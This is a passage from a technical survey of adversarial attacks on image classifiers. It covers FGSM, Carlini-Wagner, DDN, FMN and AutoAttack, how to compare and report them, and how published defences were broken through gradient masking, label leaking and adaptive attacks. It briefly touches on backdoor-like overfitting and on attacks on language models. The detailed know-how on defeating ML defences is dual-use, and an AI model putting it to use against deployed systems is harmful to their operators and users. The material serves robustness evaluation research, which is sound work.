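Giving all three attacks the same limit of ε = 0.3 does not make a comparison fair, because the limit is an L-infinity distance and the usual Carlini-Wagner attack minimises L2 distance. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so its perturbations have a much greater L2 length than those of Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner averages below are for random targets on undefended networks.

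| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| L2 length if every value changes by ε | 8.4 | 1.74 |
| Average L2 length of Carlini-Wagner perturbations | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Ratio | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Most values that a perturbation of average length can change by ε or more | 34 | 110 |

The last row follows from squaring the perturbation's length. If the length is 1.76, the squared pixel changes add up to 1.76², or about 3.10. Changing one pixel by 0.3 adds 0.09 to this sum, so at most 34 pixels can change that much.

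A Carlini-Wagner perturbation is thus about a fifth as long as the L-infinity limit allows, but it can still exceed the limit at a few pixels. Some researchers might respond by clipping the finished perturbation to the ε-box, which can easily make the attack fail. At κ = 0 the adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, and clipping removes part of the change from the pixels that contributed most to moving it there.

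Suppose an image has three pixels, and raising them changes the gap between the wrong class and the correct one at rates of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.05 respectively. Suppose also that the model picks the wrong class once the gap has moved by 0.09, and that the limit is ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Change to the three pixels | Movement of the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.110, −0.014, 0.007 | 0.090 | Succeeds, but breaks the limit |
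| Carlini-Wagner, clipped to 0.1 | 0.100, −0.014, 0.007 | 0.082 | Fails |
| FGSM at ε = 0.1 | 0.100, −0.100, 0.100 | 0.095 | Succeeds |

Carlini-Wagner finds the shortest successful perturbation, which mostly changes the first pixel. Clipping reduces that change, and the attack fails because it has already finished and cannot compensate by changing the other two pixels more, though both are well below the limit. FGSM changes every pixel by the full allowance and succeeds. A table of success rates at ε = 0.1 would therefore rank Carlini-Wagner below FGSM, even though Carlini-Wagner found the shortest perturbation, as it was designed to do.

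The opposite comparison, by mean L2 distance, is just as misleading. FGSM will look about five times worse than Carlini-Wagner at the usual limits, even on images where a much smaller ε would have fooled the model.

For a comparison at an L-infinity limit, there are two better ways to include Carlini and Wagner's ideas. Researchers can maximise the logit gap with PGD inside the ε-box, as Mądry and colleagues did, which applies the limit at every step. Or they can run the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner and count the images for which it finds an adversarial example within ε. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes this version, which doubles c from 0.00001 up to at most 20. The default is again only ten iterations, so users should raise that number first.

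For a comparison in L2 distance, researchers can calculate the Carlini-Wagner success rate at any budget by counting the adversarial examples whose distance is within it. They can run the L2 form of FGSM, which Foolbox, CleverHans and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox all provide, at the same budgets. AdvGAN already penalises L2 length during training, so its generator would need only a final step that shortens any perturbation longer than the budget.

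### What to report

Papernot and colleagues designed CleverHans partly because results from different implementations are not comparable. They ask researchers to report the library's version number, the attack and all its settings, and enough detail about the data and the model. The developers raise the first part of the version number when they fix a bug that affects benchmark results, and results from before and after the fix are not comparable.

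Their sample sentence reports an accuracy of 97.9% on images that FGSM changed with ε = 0.3, using version 2.1.0. It is a good model for reporting FGSM. They also write that a shared library assures researchers that high accuracy means a robust model. This is too strong, because even a correct implementation of FGSM is a weak attack, and a correct implementation of Carlini-Wagner is weak if it stops after too few steps.

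To repeat a test with any of the three, a reader needs the model and its accuracy on unmodified images, the pixel scale and normalisation, the library and its version, and the choice of test images, including whether the researchers left out those that the model already misclassified. The reader also needs to know whether the attack was targeted, and how the researchers picked the targets. Each attack then has settings of its own:

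- For FGSM, the reader needs ε, the distance it limits, whether the loss used correct or predicted labels, whether the code clipped pixels to the valid range, and any random start.
- For Carlini-Wagner, the reader needs the version (L2, L0 or L-infinity), κ, the first c and the number of search rounds, the steps per round and the learning rate. Early stopping and the batch size belong together, because Carlini's code and Torchattacks both decide when to stop from the total loss over a batch. The paper should also state whether the attack used logits, whether the researchers rounded the images to 8-bit values, and how they counted failures.
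- For AdvGAN, the reader needs the layers of both networks, all three loss weights, the hinge bound, κ, the perturbation limit and when the code applied it, the training images, the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. A black-box test also requires the design of the copied model and the number of queries to the target.

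## 2016 to 2026: defences that passed these tests and later failed

A test of a defence can be reported fully enough for other researchers to repeat it and still give a wrong result. In one early case, a network classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM examples from ImageNet and another on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They tested each network with the attack used in its training. The table gives ε on the 0–255 scale.

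| Attack used for training and testing | Unmodified images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM can raise accuracy by ten points because its perturbation depends on the correct label, which it uses to compute the loss. In a two-class linear model, for example, FGSM subtracts ε·sign(w) from every image of one class and adds it to every image of the other. A network that learns to recognise these two patterns can get the label from the perturbation and ignore the object in the picture. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps produce more varied and less predictable patterns.

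"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made using the correct label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this measure, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because FGSM caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

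By default, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox compute the loss with the label that the network predicts. This fixes the problem in testing because, when the prediction is wrong, the perturbation is computed from the wrong label and doesn't reveal the correct one.

The predicted label works less well for training. A network trained on predicted-label examples scored 40% to 43% under ordinary FGSM, little better than the 37% to 41% of a network with no adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 72% to 76%. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using either the least likely class or a random class as the target.

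### Gradient masking and the random start

The least-likely-class network avoided label leaking, but iterative attacks still defeated it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a slightly different one-step attack could defeat it too.

One-step adversarial training minimises the loss at the image that the attack returns. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust, so that no image within ε has a high loss. It can also lower it by bending the loss surface close to each training image, so that the gradient there no longer leads to the damaging images, which still exist. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, and it is a form of gradient masking.

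They found several signs of it in the adversarially trained Inception v3. The one-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients pointed in the wrong direction but, unlike in defensive distillation, they had not vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

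The new attack moves away from the original image before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + α·sign(random normal noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇J(x′, y))

The first line moves each pixel up or down at random by α. The second takes an FGSM step of size ε − α, so no pixel changes by more than ε. Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε.

Suppose that the loss rises by 10 for each unit that a pixel brightens, except within 0.01 of the pixel's original value, where it falls by 5 per unit. With ε = 0.1, FGSM uses only the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.85. With the random start, the attack first brightens or darkens the pixel by 0.05. The slope there is 10, so the attack then brightens the pixel by 0.05. If the random move brightened the pixel, the loss ends 0.85 higher than at the start. If it darkened the pixel, the pixel returns to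 its original value and the loss is unchanged.

The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/256. All three attacks aim at the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A random step followed by one gradient step caused more errors on the trained network than two gradient steps did, so the network's own gradient was a worse first step than a random direction. One-step examples made on an undefended Inception v4 also caused more errors on the trained network (36.3%) than examples made on the trained network itself.

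On MNIST, the random start raised the error rate on four of five adversarially trained networks, in one case from 4.3% to 40.6%. The exception was trained with input pixels dropped at random, which probably made its training examples more varied.

Kim's sample code for the random-start attack in Torchattacks takes two gradient steps. Anyone who copies it is running a short iterative attack, so reporting the result as one-step would be inaccurate.

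Tramèr and colleagues' own defence is ensemble training, one of the three that AdvGAN's designers later tested. It relies on the network in training being unable to distort the gradients of other networks. Against attacks transferred from networks it had not trained with, the worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. An attacker who had the defended network's parameters and used either a random start or several steps still did about as well as before.

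### Catastrophic overfitting

Defenders can also use the random start in training, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that it helps one-step training avoid label leaking and gradient masking. But an MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with their random-start attack classified over 90% of examples from that attack correctly, and only 18% of examples from 20-step PGD.

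Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found a version of FGSM training that works. They start each pixel at a random offset between −ε and ε from its original value, take one FGSM step and clip the result to the ε-box. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD |
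|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The one-step networks trained to the end took about 12 minutes, and the PGD network took 69. The two zeros result from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses within an epoch or two partway through training while the network stays robust to FGSM.

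Wong and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Tramèr and colleagues' version has the same problem, because a random move of ε/2 followed by a step of ε/2 also ends at −ε, 0 or ε. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, more of the pixel changes fell between these values than when they ran it on a robust network.

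This would explain why the step size matters. If a pixel starts at a uniformly random point in the box and moves upwards by 8/255, it ends at the edge half the time. With a step of 10/255, it ends there 62.5% of the time, and with a step of 16/255 it always does, so the random start no longer adds any variety.

Over ten training runs on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues' version of one-step training averaged 35% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Wong and colleagues also used exact verification to check that this robustness was real. On a small MNIST network, verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

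Two recent explanations of the collapse cover different parts of the process. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared a network before and after the collapse and found that it had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. The trigger here would be the training perturbation, which is close to the explanation of label leaking. One remedy in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, fits this account because it removes label information during training.

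*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) looks for the cause in the network's weights. Its experiment saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the attack used in training still failed to fool the network. Weight drift could be how a network reaches this collapse, and the lost features and learned trigger could be the result, so the three explanations need not conflict.

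*SORA* (2026) sorts methods of preventing catastrophic overfitting by strategy. Some add randomness to the training attack, some penalise abnormal adversarial examples, some adapt the step size as training proceeds, and others start from perturbations saved earlier in training. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, none of this makes the collapse predictable, and the strongest fast methods are chosen "as much for their luck as for their design".

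The collapse is comparatively easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped.

### Nine defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a major conference. All nine papers argued, without mathematical proof, that an attacker with full access would fail. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

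They distinguish three causes and use a different technique against each:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards.
- Some defences behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
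- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

The original tests often included a baseline attack. For example, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was first tested only with a single gradient step. A later attack took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random versions of the network at each step, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

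Carlini-Wagner had failed on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one a generator can produce. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack fooled the most vulnerable version on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. Defense-GAN finds its replacement by many steps of gradient descent, and backpropagating through all of them did not work. Athalye and colleagues replaced those steps with an approximation and reduced accuracy to 55%, which made Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

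A third defence measured how close an image lies to its neighbours in the network's inner layers. Its designers added this measure to the Carlini-Wagner objective and reported that the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues instead made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2% at ε = 0.015, and the detector accepted 97% of the examples as genuine, about the same share as for real images.

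The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and their published claims held up. For one, cascade adversarial training, the designers had used a strong Carlini-Wagner attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The Carlini-Wagner result was accurate because nothing in the defence interfered with the attack.

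### Thirteen defences from 2020

Athalye and colleagues asked designers to evaluate defences with adaptive attacks, which are built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers that tried to do this had risen from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences to represent different strategies, and reduced the accuracy or detection rate of every one.

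At least five of the thirteen papers had included Carlini-Wagner in their tests. The attack had failed, or seemed to fail, for different reasons:

| Defence | Problem with the original test | Original result | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Carlini-Wagner minimised L2, but the test measured L-infinity | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Carlini-Wagner and PGD examples are easy to recognise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
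| Generative classifiers | The loss combined too many terms | PGD and Carlini-Wagner ineffective | 99–100% attack success on CIFAR-10 |
| Sparse Fourier transform | The attack ignored the defence | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |

The Odds are Odd proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. The noise pushes many Carlini-Wagner examples back over the decision boundary. The network is unusually confident about PGD examples, so the noise changes their logits unusually little. Tramèr and colleagues created adversarial examples whose logits matched those of a genuine image from another class. These examples looked normal in both respects, and once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them.

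The Fourier defence compresses an image before classifying it. The original test used the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner to make adversarial examples on an undefended classifier, then compressed them. Tramèr and colleagues ran the same attack on the compression and the classifier together. It changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

The ensemble's paper tested many attacks, including FGSM, three iterative variants of it, and Carlini-Wagner. But the three iterative attacks were so similar that they were likely to fail together, and each ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions of the longer attack to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

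Faulty attack code misled another team, whose version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. At ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the Carlini-Wagner logit gap, although success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most. The gradient of cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller when a network is confident than when it is undecided, so without the sign function the cross-entropy attack hardly changed the images.

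Some defences described as "circumvented" kept part of their accuracy under attack. One that adversarially trains a detector for each class still had 37% accuracy after the best attack, down from 55%, though ordinary PGD training achieves more than 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done almost everything right, except that they used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

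### One failure in detail: error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence trains several networks, each of which sorts images into two groups of classes. Each class has a codeword that lists its correct group, 0 or 1, for every network. With four networks, a cat might be 0110 and a dog 1010. If the networks output 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for an image, the nearest codeword is the cat's. An attacker has to change several outputs at once, and because each network has learned a different task, a perturbation that fools one should not fool the rest.

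Verma and Swami's defence reportedly had 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure is impossible against a competent attack, because a perturbation of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. Verma and Swami had taken the decline in accuracy at larger ε as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network ends with a sigmoid, which maps its score to a value between 0 and 1. The code then takes a logarithm, applies softmax, and takes another logarithm to compute cross-entropy. As in defensive distillation, rounding can remove the gradient. For a score of 20, the sigmoid is about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0.

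The adapted attack has five parts:

1. Remove the sigmoid from each network and the logarithm that follows it, so that gradients reach the pixels.
2. Replace cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner logit gap, and maximise misclassification with PGD. This alone brings accuracy below 20%.
3. Aim at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
4. Repeat each attempt from five random starting points.
5. Accept an adversarial example from any of the 100 steps, even if the last step loses it.

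Together, these components reduced accuracy to under 5% at the original perturbation limit of 0.031. All of them were already well known, and the logit gap dated from 2016. Tramèr and colleagues say that their attacks in general also used well-known components. These attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

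### Warning signs

Several of these failures were visible in the published results. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that should make a reader suspect the attack, because each contradicts something that must be true of a good attack. Carlini and colleagues followed in 2019 with longer guidelines for evaluations.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | An iterative attack can search more of the same box | On the trained Inception v3, one step after a random start beat two steps |
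| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker could use the black-box method | Transferred examples cut one 2018 defence to 67% accuracy, and a direct attack only to 80% |
| An unlimited perturbation does not always succeed | The attacker could replace the whole image | Carlini-Wagner succeeded on under 5% of images against Defense-GAN |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | A working gradient should be a better guide than chance | Random changes cut the generative classifier to below 50% on MNIST |
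| A larger ε does not help the attack | The larger box contains the smaller one | With label leaking, accuracy rose between ε = 2 and ε = 8 |

The first sign, FGSM beating PGD, applies only to white-box attacks, because one-step examples often transfer better than iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues took examples that fooled one Inception v3 model and tested them on a second one. 56% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second model, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class.

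Researchers can check for most of these problems with little effort by plotting accuracy against ε until it reaches zero or chance, and by adding steps and restarts until the result stops changing. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten restarts against the defence that kept 37% accuracy, accuracy fell by only one more point, which is part of why they trust the figure.

A defence can pass these checks and still fail. *The Odds are Odd* showed no clear warning sign. Readers also cannot always tell from a defence's design that masking is likely. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a model with no rounding, compression or other step that blocks gradients. A small convolutional network in front of the classifier caused the masking.

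### What cheap baselines are still good for

FGSM is still useful because it can expose an iterative attack that is failing. Tramèr and colleagues also call attacks that ignore the defence a helpful sanity check, though they would put those results in an appendix. A defence that fails such a test needs no further study, and simple attacks are easier to debug.

Adding a baseline also cannot make an evaluation worse if the researcher combines results image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If FGSM fools half the images and PGD fools the other half, the robust accuracy is 0%, even though each attack alone gives 50%. A baseline does harm when the researcher treats a fast attack's failure as evidence that the defence works.

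*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2025) argues that poor evaluations have slowed progress even on small image perturbations, which it calls a "toy" problem. It considers the problems in work on large language models less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Anyone can check an adversarial image, but a general-purpose language model has no single task to secure, so researchers first have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Designers overestimated the image defences that failed in 2020 even though the problem was clearly defined.

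## 2018 to 2026: newer attacks measured against the three

The Carlini-Wagner attack spends most of its computation searching for the trade-off constant c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* includes a histogram in which the best value ranges from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a ratio of about 65,000 to one. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. Several newer minimum-norm attacks don't use this constant. Their papers compare them with Carlini-Wagner, but the amount of computation allowed for Carlini-Wagner varies widely between papers.

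### DDN: adjusting the length directly

The same paper proposes DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", which keeps the direction of the perturbation separate from its L2 length ε:

1. Start from the original image with ε = 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, rescale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current image already fools the network, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
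4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 8-bit values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then return the closest image that fooled the network.

The 5% follows from the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, which has a length of 1/255. With rounding, the attack must be able to get below 1.5/255, and shrinking from 1 to that length in 100 steps requires a reduction of about 5% per step.

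In the simple model used earlier, the class boundary lies at a distance of 0.75. DDN's first step moves the image a distance of 1.05, which fools the network. Seven reductions bring the perturbation's length to 0.733, which fails, and one increase brings it back to 0.770, which succeeds. One reduction and one increase multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly and reach 0.751 at step 29. Carlini-Wagner needed nine complete optimisations to narrow down c in the same model.

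DDN can use cross-entropy without stalling on very small gradients because it rescales every gradient. It increases or decreases ε based only on the network's prediction, so it doesn't have to balance the loss against the distance.

The DDN paper tests untargeted attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset, using the network designs from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tests. It gives Carlini-Wagner three budgets: the full nine rounds of 10,000 steps, four rounds of 25 steps, and one round of 100 steps with a fixed c. For the two short versions, it reports the best of 35 combinations of learning rate and starting c on each dataset. DDN uses the same settings throughout.

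| Attack | Most steps | MNIST, mean L2 | MNIST, gradients used | CIFAR-10, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 54,007 | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4 × 25 | 1.738 | 100 | 0.192 | 60 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 × 100 | 1.592 | 100 | 0.173 | 91 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 100 | 0.150 | 100 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 1,000 | 0.148 | 1,000 |

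Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. Limiting Carlini-Wagner to four rounds of 25 steps made its perturbations about 25% longer than the full attack's on both datasets. DDN with 100 steps produced perturbations within 5% of the full attack's length on MNIST and slightly shorter ones on CIFAR-10, using several hundred times fewer gradients.

The short versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack did much worse when the attacker had to reach the hardest target class. On MNIST, 100 steps with a fixed c succeeded on 31.7% of images and four rounds of 25 steps on 69.9%, while DDN with 100 steps succeeded on all of them. The fixed-c version's mean distance of 2.61 covers only the images on which it succeeded, so it isn't directly comparable with the full attack's 2.54.

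The full Carlini-Wagner attack was still slightly better in some tests. Averaged over all targets on CIFAR-10, its mean distance was 0.280, against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps. DDN's advantage on these two datasets is therefore speed. On ImageNet, DDN was both faster and had a smaller mean distance. With 100 steps, it took ten minutes for 1,000 photographs and averaged 0.38, with 99.6% success. Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours and averaged 0.47.

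DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. An MNIST network trained on DDN examples kept 87.2% accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The L2 test puts the PGD-trained network at a disadvantage because it was trained against L-infinity perturbations.

### Brendel and Bethge's attack: starting from the wrong side

FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DDN all start at or near the original image, where a defended network's gradients may be useless. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already puts in another class. It finds the decision boundary with a binary search of up to ten steps along the line between this image and the original, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

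At each step, it treats the boundary as flat and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise the new distance to the original, subject to staying on the estimated boundary, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and moving no further than r

The radius r is the only setting to choose. Like Carlini-Wagner, the attack uses the difference between two logits, whose gradient gives the boundary's direction, but it has no penalty to balance against distance.

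Brendel and colleagues took unusual care over the older attacks in this comparison. They tried up to 96 settings for Carlini-Wagner, with five repetitions, and kept the best result for each image. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, with a provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
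| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Carlini-Wagner was almost as good as the newest attack on three of these networks but, even after tuning, nearly three times worse on the PGD-trained MNIST network. This is probably because it has to cross a region far from the boundary, where it can get stuck. DDN is faster than Carlini-Wagner but did worse on ResNet-50.

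The new attack came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. It was also easier to tune. Changing r by a factor of 100 from its best value, in either direction, worsened the result by less than 15%. Changing Carlini-Wagner's learning rate by a factor of ten worsened its result by almost 50%, and larger errors made the attack fail completely. A new attack can therefore easily beat Carlini-Wagner just because the baseline was not tuned.

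### FMN: the same idea for every distance

DDN works only for L2. In 2021, Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the approach to L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Their attack, FMN, alternates between adjusting ε and taking a gradient step inside it. It differs from DDN in three main ways:

- It uses the logit gap as its loss.
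- A perturbation may be shorter than ε. DDN always stretches it to the full length, which causes trouble for distances such as L0.
- Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the logit gap by the size of its gradient.

In the simple model, the gap starts at 3 and shrinks by 4 per unit of distance. FMN's first estimate is therefore 3/4 = 0.75, which is the exact distance to the boundary. On a real network the gap does not shrink linearly, so the attack keeps correcting ε by smaller and smaller percentages.

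Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 queries, counting each forward pass as one query. Carlini-Wagner had nine rounds of up to 250 steps, so it could finish only four within the limit unless some rounds stopped early. Pintor's team tested 16 combinations of learning rate and starting c, first choosing the best combination for each image and then using one for the whole dataset.

On an undefended MNIST network, with the best settings for each image, the median was 1.49 for Carlini-Wagner, 1.46 for DDN, 1.43 for Brendel-Bethge and 1.41 for FMN. Carlini-Wagner took 110 queries to come within 10% of its own final result, DDN took 12 and FMN took 16. On an MNIST network with a certified defence, DDN's median was 0.79 and FMN's 0.94. Carlini-Wagner has no median for that network, presumably because it failed on more than half the images.

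FMN also lowered the robust accuracy of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network at an L2 limit of 0.5. The network's designers had claimed 67.9%, and the best earlier evaluation had measured 66.4%. FMN reduced it to 65.5% on its 1,000 test images.

### How the budget changes Carlini-Wagner's result

The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues appears in all three papers. The table gives the median L2 distance of untargeted attacks on it.

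| Test | Carlini-Wagner's allowance | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Newest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN's designers | Up to 90,000 steps, one setting | 2.11 | 1.90 | – |
| Brendel and colleagues | Best of up to 96 settings for each image | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Pintor and colleagues | 1,000 queries, best of 16 settings for each image | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Pintor and colleagues | 1,000 queries, one setting | 5.15 | 2.01 | 1.42 |

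The test images and code differ between rows, so small differences mean little. But Carlini-Wagner's median varies by a factor of 2.4, far more than DDN's. A new attack with a median of 2.5 would be worse than Carlini-Wagner in the first row and better in the other three. Even the long run in the first row gives a distance almost twice the 1.15 that Brendel and Bethge's attack found.

A win over Carlini-Wagner at 1,000 queries therefore shows that the new attack is more efficient. Only a comparison with a full Carlini-Wagner run can show whether it also finds smaller perturbations. On a defended network, even a full run is a weak baseline, because it may stop far from the closest adversarial example.

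### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that a researcher testing a defence at a given ε would have no step size to choose. Its standard version runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, maximises cross-entropy.
- A targeted APGD maximises a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes one after another.
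- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, repeatedly steps to an estimate of the nearest class boundary while staying close to the original image.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ε-box. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best image so far. The search thus shifts from exploring to refining, and the researcher sets only ε.

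Targeted APGD builds on a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, with y as the correct class, it is

DLR = −(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator is the Carlini-Wagner logit gap. Dividing it by a second difference between logits removes the effect of scale. For logits of 9, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −5/8 = −0.625. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is still −500/800 = −0.625. Defensive distillation inflated logits in this way and stopped attacks that used cross-entropy. The targeted form replaces the highest other logit with the target's logit and adjusts the denominator.

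Almost all defences had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported. Researchers who use it no longer have to decide whether PGD ran for enough steps or whether to add Carlini-Wagner, and results from papers that use it at the same ε are directly comparable. But AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure, and a defence can pass one without being robust, as the adaptive attacks of 2020 showed for other tests.

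### RobustBench

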